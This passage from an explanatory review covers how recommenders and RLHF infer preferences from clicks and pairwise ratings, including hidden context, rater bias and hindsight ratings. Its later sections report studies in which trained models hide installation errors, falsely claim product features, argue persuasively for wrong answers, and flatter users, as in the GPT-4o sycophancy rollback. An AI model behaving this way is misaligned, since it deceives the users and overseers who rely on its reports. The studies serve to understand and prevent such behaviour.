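| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received recommendations based on their ideal preferences were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. A platform that compared the two models by clicks would choose the other model, even though the people who used it said they benefited less.

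People also value enjoyment, which was higher with the first model. The experiment therefore does not show that ideal preferences should replace actual ones. It also tested only one article, so it cannot show whether people would keep returning to a feed full of finance tips.

### Stated preferences are biased too

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than surveys, because what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants to hear. Some of Khambatta and colleagues' participants might have said they felt better off after reading about personal finance because it seemed the respectable answer. Their willingness to pay more is only partial evidence against this, because they named a price without having to pay it.

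The preferences people state in surveys can also raise concerns. Milli and colleagues built each user a feed from the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 the user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents, and it was about as hostile towards them as Twitter's. Favouring the less hostile tweet when ratings were tied reduced the problem. The researchers caution that users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the 20 tweets had included more of them.

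The survey may still have measured users' preferences accurately. People may want one-sided feeds even on reflection, in which case the conflict is between what they want and what is good for public debate. The pattern may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, but contained a similar amount of news from the other side.

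Knowing what people want is also not enough to build a feed they like. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed users about their preferences and turned the answers into instructions for ranking posts. Participants added many new preferences and approved the instructions, but did not prefer the resulting feeds to a baseline that used fewer details. The interviews had not established which preferences mattered most, so a minor wish could push out posts that met a major one. A system that learns from statements therefore needs its own human model, including assumptions about how people trade one stated wish against another.

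Two field experiments from 2026 tested whether platforms can rely less on engagement without spoiling the experience. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared platforms' default rankings with five alternatives among 9,386 users. Four of the alternatives aimed to reduce political polarization, and the paper's subtitle reports less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". The results suggest that such changes need not reduce enjoyment or engagement much. However, researchers decided what a better feed would contain, and neither experiment tested whether a feed can match each user's own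 reflective preferences.

### Clicks do not record how much someone likes an item

A platform can lose a lot of value by maximizing engagement even if its users never give in to temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies users who always choose what they like best. The users' choices follow McFadden's version of the noisy-rational formula, in which the random part represents taste rather than mistakes.

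The platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Suppose that, before adding the random part of taste, popular items are worth 1 to everyone, niche items are worth 9 to one user in ten and −1 to the rest, and picking neither is worth 0. If the platform shows two popular items, users pick one 84% of the time. If it shows one of each kind, users who love niche items almost always pick something, but the others do so only 76% of the time, so average engagement falls to 78%. The average value to users, including the random part, rises from 1.86 to 2.17. Engagement doesn't reflect this gain because every pick counts the same, whether the item is worth 1 or 9 to the user.

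Besbes and colleagues propose showing a mixture of popular and niche items at first, then switching to popular items for users who seem not to like niche ones. The loss of engagement is small for a platform that gives a lot of weight to future engagement, because it tests each user's taste early and benefits from what it learns for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per recommendation, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises the value to users by 53%, compared with showing only popular items.

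These figures come from a case where very few users like niche items, but those few like them enormously. Most of the gain goes to that small group, and the advantage would be smaller if tastes differed less. Still, the platform can achieve this gain without measuring value, just by offering items that some people might love and seeing who picks them.

### How patient users must be to steer a feed

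Users can also try to correct a feed themselves, as many people in Cen and colleagues' survey did. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead users would have to look for the effort to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to open an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. The algorithm learns from what users open and tries to maximize the total time they spend.

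Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a useful one for 4. If the user opens everything, the algorithm will show tempting videos. The user has to open tempting videos less than 40% of the time to make useful ones the better choice for the algorithm, because each tempting video shown then brings in less than 4 minutes on average. But each time the user refuses a tempting video, they also give up whatever small reward it would have brought.

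Whether steering the algorithm is worthwhile depends on the user's discount factor. Suppose, as a simplification, that a tempting video is worth 1 to the user and a useful one 1.5, and that the algorithm switches permanently to useful videos after the user refuses a certain number of tempting ones in a row. If one refusal is enough, steering is worthwhile for anyone with a discount factor above 0.67. If it takes five, the discount factor has to be above 0.92. An algorithm may require more refusals when many other users really prefer the tempting videos.

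Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon of this kind. Users who look further ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they want. For the rest, the best strategy is to accept the tempting videos, and the algorithm keeps supplying them.

Users can shorten the horizon substantially with a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings them no reward but shows that they do not want more of the same. Twitter's "See less often" button is similar, and Milli used it as a trusted signal for interpreting users' other behaviour. In Shirali's model, the algorithm is given a description of how each type of user behaves, so it can interpret the extra click. A real platform would have to learn this, and one that counted the click as engagement would show the user more of what they were trying to avoid.

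## Pairwise ratings of chatbot answers: assuming one score and random error

Like a click, a rater's choice between two chatbot answers does not show how strongly the rater preferred the chosen one. Developers also pool choices from many raters, who may want different things.

### From a choice to a reward model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The first stage uses the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option case of the noisy-rational formula, with the network's scores as the rewards and β fixed at 1.

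The training program adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. For each rating, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network gives A a 73% probability of being chosen, so the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The adjustments raise the scores of chosen answers and lower those of rejected ones, and they are larger where the prediction was further off.

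Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and 60% choose A. The average loss is lowest when the network also predicts 60%, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by the log-odds of choosing A, ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself. It defines an answer's score as k × ln(the answer's probability under the new chatbot ÷ its probability under the original one), where k is a constant that the designer sets, often to 0.1. It then uses these scores in the same formula and minimizes the same loss. Direct methods therefore make the same assumptions about preferences, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Even if only 60% of raters choose A over B, with k at 0.1 the loss is lowest when the new chatbot's odds of giving A instead of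 B are about 58 times the original chatbot's.

Both methods assume that each answer has a single score that applies to every rater. The formula also uses the same β for every rater and question, so it treats all raters as equally reliable on every question. And it assumes that when raters choose the lower-scoring answer, their errors don't depend on what the answers contain.

Developers often collect more information than the formula uses. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale that raters used in work on early versions of the chatbot Claude to indicate how much better one answer was. Almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

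### A majority with mild preferences

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit, 40% prefer B by 5 units, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. The reward model scores A higher by 0.41, but B is better by 1.4 units on average (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60:40 split means that A is slightly better for everyone and that 40% of raters made a mistake.

More ratings would not correct this. If the majority preferred A by 5 units and the minority preferred B by 1, A's average value would be 2.6 higher than B's, but the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". Here, it is the rater's group. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always rank answers by average value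 from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot learns from its users' ratings, it mentions the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

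It is debatable whether the answer with the higher average value should always win. Averaging requires someone to decide how to compare one person's units with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. But a developer who uses the standard method ignores strength of preference without deliberately deciding to, because the formula treats disagreement as error.

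Random error can partly restore the missing information, as it did for the demonstrator choosing between two actions. If the raters in the example choose noisily with β = 1, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. A's overall share is then 44%, and the reward model correctly scores B higher, but only by 0.24. If the raters make fewer errors, with β = 3, A's share rises to 57% and the model again scores A higher.

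Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the reward model generally ranks answers correctly if the hidden part of each answer's value is independent of the others and follows the same distribution for every answer. Raters' ordinary slips may meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example does not, because income affects how much people value information about the grant far more than how much they value most other answers.

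### Scores that depend on the other answers

When there are more than two answers, the reward model may rank one answer above another even if most raters prefer the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B.

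Raters can change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the majority falsely reported preferring C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot may therefore have a reason to do this, much as a user might press "dislike" on a song they enjoy to change what a music player recommends.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, combines ratings of which answer is more helpful with ratings of which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness. The figure for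 the combined model was 25%, because its training data did not include which instruction each rating was based on.

The researchers then trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The method can detect that something is missing but not identify what. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13%, with almost no loss of accuracy on helpfulness compared with the standard combined model.

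### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. Researchers often measure it with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs of answers, many of them about science or programming and rated by specialists. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 0.52 for conversations about dementia care. The first figure uses a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, so the two are not directly comparable. When people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

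High agreement can also depend on how developers process the ratings. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after at least two people had reviewed each rating. Such reviews can catch careless work, but they may also remove honest disagreement.

Part of the disagreement comes from individuals' own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult and errors were independent, raters would have picked the answer they really preferred 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People were less consistent when they had originally marked an answer "slightly better" than when they had marked it "much better", as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for answers with similar scores.

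*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found a similar pattern in moral dilemmas. People changed their answers more often in difficult scenarios, where they also agreed less with one another. The options in those scenarios may have been close in value, or people may have been less reliable at judging them (a lower β), and again the choices alone cannot show which. A reward model that assumes equal reliability will represent all of the inconsistency as closeness in value.

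Inconsistent ratings may also be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which people scored single items on 100-point scales. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a dataset about harmful requests, researchers identified three pairs of differently worded requests with the same meaning. Raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases.

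Less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Random error around a shared opinion should not produce such a difference. The scale may explain part of it, however, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 19% of requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing them produces better reward models.

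### Length, lists and confidence

If raters consistently prefer a feature such as length, it becomes part of the score. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in the PRISM dataset. It compared answers to the same question and controlled for which chatbot had produced each one and where it appeared on the screen. People rated an answer 5.6 points higher if it was one standard deviation longer than the others. Lists and headings added 1.9 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers took away 2.1.

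These effects are not necessarily biases. The data date from late 2023, and the median answer was only 57 words long, so longer answers may often have been more useful. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, compared with 7% who asked for a shorter one. But raters also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, even though length alone does not make an answer true.

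Participants' stated priorities did little to explain their ratings. Those who said they cared more about a quality, such as factuality or safety, did not on average give significantly more weight to the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it. This may be partly because the features were poor measures of those qualities, since participants did give higher scores to chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on the qualities the raters cared about.

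Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences without choosing the features in advance. They trained a network to break the differences between answers into a small number of recurring features, then had a language model describe each one. The table shows how some of these features changed an answer's predicted chance of winning when length was held constant.

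| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where users compare chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
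| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

Confidence improves an answer's ratings in some settings and lowers them in others. Reddit users liked unqualified answers, whereas PRISM participants, who often discussed controversial topics, preferred neutrality. Preferences also differ within a dataset. The overall preference for bullet points in Community Alignment is very strong, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its raters prefer paragraphs, and a single score favors bullet points for them too.

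Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Community Alignment raters strongly disfavoured answers that emphasized sustainability, apparently because it was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when someone asks about it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models and chatbots they tested as judges chose a different answer from the human majority in 39% of cases overall. People tended slightly to reject the exaggerated versions (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to prefer them (+0.36).

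The training data may help to explain this. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If format alone caused this preference, a list would add ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345) = 0.64 to an answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model. A plain answer that would win 60% of the time on content alone would then win only 44% of the time against an answer with a list. The effect of format could be smaller, since the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

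Training the chatbot can enlarge such a preference because the chatbot learns to use whatever raises its score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that a slight preference for length in the ratings can become much stronger during training. It also cites methods that reduced the influence of length but made reward models less accurate, especially on questions where raters had good reason to want a longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared correct answers to school mathematics questions with wordier versions of them. An older reward model favoured the wordier versions, but current ones could penalize them.

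Instructions may reduce the influence of style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told its raters to focus on substance, and they mentioned style in only 5.9% of their written explanations. This evidence is limited because people may not know that formatting influenced them. In Chen and colleagues' data, the reasons people gave for their choices reflected their impressions of an answer more than its measurable features. Even with better instructions, people may be unable to tell that a flattering or mistaken answer will harm them later.

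### Models that allow for context

Psychologists have developed choice models in which people's errors depend on which options are offered. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give the example of two trips, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% choose Paris and 30% choose London. Adding a London trip without coffee, which is clearly worse than the original London trip, might then raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. The noisy-rational formula cannot produce this increase, because adding an option always reduces the share of every other option.

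De Peuter and colleagues adapted a model in which people have two imperfect sources of information: a rough estimate of each option's overall value, and comparisons of individual attributes, such as which trip includes coffee. People combine both sources and choose the option that seems best. Adding the worse London trip gives them another comparison that favors the original London trip, so the original looks better. In this model, a person's preferences stay the same while their estimates of the options change.

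Calculating the exact probabilities would take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They tested their model on human choices between hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts. One version predicted new choices better than the Bradley-Terry model in all four datasets, with a prediction loss between 1% and 6% lower. On cars, a simpler model in which the weight of each attribute depended on the options predicted choices even better.

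The choice of model made a much larger difference to the inferred values. In the voting-district study, people compared pairs of districts by how compact they looked, and small groups separately ranked larger sets. The Bradley-Terry model's scores agreed only slightly with those rankings, with a correlation of 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The new model reached 0.62, although it reduced the prediction loss by only 2%. A developer who chose between models by how well they predicted ratings might therefore think the difference hardly mattered.

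The comparison used only six sets of rankings, and the new model needed carefully chosen initial assumptions to give consistent results. The comparison also doesn't show that the model would improve chatbots. Hotels have a price and a review score, but somebody would have to decide which attributes of a chatbot's answer to compare. De Peuter and colleagues add that a realistic model would also need to describe how people read and interpret the answers.

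### Judging part of a behaviour

Developers also use pairwise ratings to train robots, often by showing people two short clips. The standard formula adds up the rewards in each clip, so what could happen afterwards does not affect the predicted choice. Dandekar and colleagues contrast this with a model that Knox and colleagues published in 2024, which uses regret instead. The regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, where both values include future rewards. The two models score a clip as follows:

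summed reward: score = total reward of the steps shown

regret: score = −(total regret of the steps shown)

Both add discounting, and both put the scores into the noisy-rational formula.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. The first clip shows three steps towards the goal, the second shows three steps away from it, and neither reaches the goal. The summed reward is −3 in both clips, so the standard model predicts an even split. But each step away lowers the best total the robot can still achieve by 2 points, one for the step itself and one for the step back. The regret is 0 in the first clip and 6 in the second, so with β = 1 and no discounting, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

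If people judge by regret and the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it will infer that a step towards the goal earns 2 points more than a step away, even though both have the same reward. The learner treats the long-term benefit of an action as an immediate reward, as a recommender may when a user clicks on a song to steer future recommendations.

The same ambiguity can arise when a chatbot answer is one turn in a longer conversation. A clarifying question may have little use in itself but lead to a better answer later. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF raters preferred direct advice to clarifying questions. The raters may have judged only the text in front of them, or they may have doubted that the chatbot would make good use of their reply.

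Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people instead consider what they think the agent can do. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while after a risky one the agent either wins or loses 1 point. A rater who expects the agent to win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. If the agent actually wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and following the rater's choice makes the agent worse.

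The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect ratings by asking people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair had one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 per group.

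People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the car drive well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to give the more cautious ratings. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

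The crash may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, without changing their beliefs about this particular car. Dandekar and colleagues note that participants' written comments were more critical of the car's skills after the crash video, which supports their explanation but does not rule out the other one. The analysis used only ratings that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect may differ in ordinary data.

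In a separate simulation, the researchers varied both how often an agent acted at random and how often the rater thought it did. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness tested. For example, an agent that never acted at random earned 7.9 points on average if the rater knew this and 3.5 if the rater thought it acted at random half the time. At the remaining level, where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, results were better when the rater wrongly believed it never did than when the rater knew the true rate.

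Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters representative examples of the agent's behaviour before they begin. Otherwise, a learner that doesn't account for raters' beliefs could wrongly interpret a low opinion of the car's driving as a general preference for caution, and apply it even after the car has improved.

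## Ratings given before the consequences are known

When people rate a clip of a car driving, their beliefs about the car's skill affect the rating because the clip ends before the journey does. Ratings of chatbot answers have the same problem. People usually rate an answer when they read it, but much of its value depends on what happens after they act on it. The reward model is trained on that rating, without data on what happened afterwards.

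An early rating can be wrong for three reasons:

- The outcome may still lie in the future, so the rater has to guess it, as when a chatbot recommends a restaurant.
- The answer may already be right or wrong, but the rater lacks the time, skill or access to check it, as with a long computer program.
- The rater may enjoy an answer now and later regret following it, as with advice that takes their side in a quarrel.

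Asking the person to rate the restaurant again after dinner would correct the first rating, and an expert could check the program. Asking again about the quarrel helps only if the person has come to see it differently. These errors are systematic, so collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove them.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Even a rater who cares only about the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot's answer may be the main evidence they have. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value an answer:

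foresight value = the average value of the possible outcomes, using the rater's beliefs about how likely each one is

hindsight value = the same average, using a model of the world that does not depend on what the chatbot told the rater

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by helping the user or by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, and neither of two shops has one. The first shop's chatbot tells the shopper this, and the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0. The second shop's chatbot wrongly says that one of its televisions has 8K, and the shopper buys it. A television with 8K would be worth 1, and one without it is worth −1. If the shopper is 90% sure that the claim is true, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With β = 1, the shopper prefers the second chatbot 69% of the time if they rate it before the television arrives, and 27%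 of the time if they rate it afterwards.

Liang and colleagues tested this in simulated online shopping, restaurant recommendation and course advice. The chatbot could see the facts about three options, but the user had to ask for them. A user who chose nothing scored 0, and one who chose an option without the feature they needed scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

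The training data came from a language model that played the user and compared pairs of conversations. When this simulated user judged them immediately, training steadily raised its satisfaction but lowered the true score, which ended below zero in the shopping task. One chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated user first saw a simulated outcome of its decision, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

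Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. If it wrongly predicts that a television will break, it makes that error whatever the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings made after simulated outcomes. Each participant had a requirement that the purchase should meet, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot a second time, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

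| Outcome | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with the true score for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but not for the other one. So ratings that are informative about one chatbot may not be informative about a chatbot trained to raise them.

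The experiment gave the chatbot an unusually good opportunity to mislead, because only it could see the product facts. Participants were not spending their own money, and the training ratings came from a language model instead of people. The method also needs an outcome that someone can simulate, and predicting how a career change will turn out is much harder than looking up whether a television has 8K resolution.

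### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Some outcomes have already occurred when a person gives a rating, but the person can't see them. For example, a chatbot may have searched the web or run commands on a computer, while the user sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, raters follow the noisy-rational formula, but the reward in the exponent is the average reward they expect given what they can see.

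In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. One attempt in three succeeds. The rater sees a success message, an error message or an empty log. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so they value the empty log at −0.5.

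| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value according to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries to install and shows any error | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Tries to install and hides any error | −1.33 | 1.67 |

The assistant should leave the computer alone, but training on these ratings teaches it to attempt the installation and hide any failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the results more than they would if the assistant acted in the best way. Their definition does not require an intent to deceive.

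Raters who are too sceptical cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant installs the software successfully, but a short log leaves the rater only 50% sure that it worked. They value the result at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 instead of 6. A long log would convince them, but they subtract 1 for having to read it, so they value that result at 5. The assistant learns to write long logs, although the user would be better off with short ones. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for this behaviour, in which the assistant gives up some real value to make a better impression.

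They prove that if training on unlimited ratings produces behaviour that is not truly the best available, that behaviour has one or both of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that training finds the behaviour with the highest inferred reward.

A learner that knows what raters believe can sometimes recover the true values from their ratings. In the installation example, suppose it knows about the 90:10 belief and that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. It can then solve 0.9 × (value of doing nothing) − 0.1 × 5 = −0.5 and find that doing nothing is worth 0. If no rater ever saw a visible failure, many pairs of values for doing nothing and for failure would fit the same −0.5. Lang and colleagues prove that some such ambiguities remain even when the learner knows the rater's beliefs exactly.

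### Wrong answers that persuade

A rater can also see the whole answer and still miss its errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such errors harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

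The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

The reading models were trained on scores from one of two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

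| Task | Change in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scores based on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scores based on general comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed with training. Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the results. The trained reading models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

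In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The model answering the questions usually could not find the right answer, and the reward models could not have recognized it, so they could reward little except persuasive argument.

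Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general comparisons, using the full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the newer model and the prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose.

They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they do not know whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. A strict length limit in that experiment may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

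Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the reward models' limited information as realistic, because human raters often lack information too. That reasonably describes many real ratings, but it makes the reading experiment an example of the problem that Lang and colleagues studied. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that training produces misleading answers when the rater and the model both have the information they need. The evaluators' mistakes still show how poorly people distinguish a good argument from a correct answer when they have only a few minutes to check.

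### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update used these ratings as an additional reward signal in training. OpenAI had found the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong, but they could also favour agreeable answers. The update included other changes, such as better use of memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had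 been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how users react to different versions, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

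The A/B test was a weak check on the new training signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If people like flattery when they read it, they will reward it during training and again during testing. The expert testers instead judged whether the model was behaving as it should, and they came closer to noticing the problem.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

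This account comes from the company responsible, which had good access to the evidence but had only just begun to investigate. It does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, so the update might have been too sycophantic even without that data.

### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery more easily than a product release can. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. In 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

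The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half had a chatbot that took their side, and the others had one that did not.

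People in the live conversations rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt more strongly that they had been in the right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). Both of these effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants in those conflicts wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read the flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

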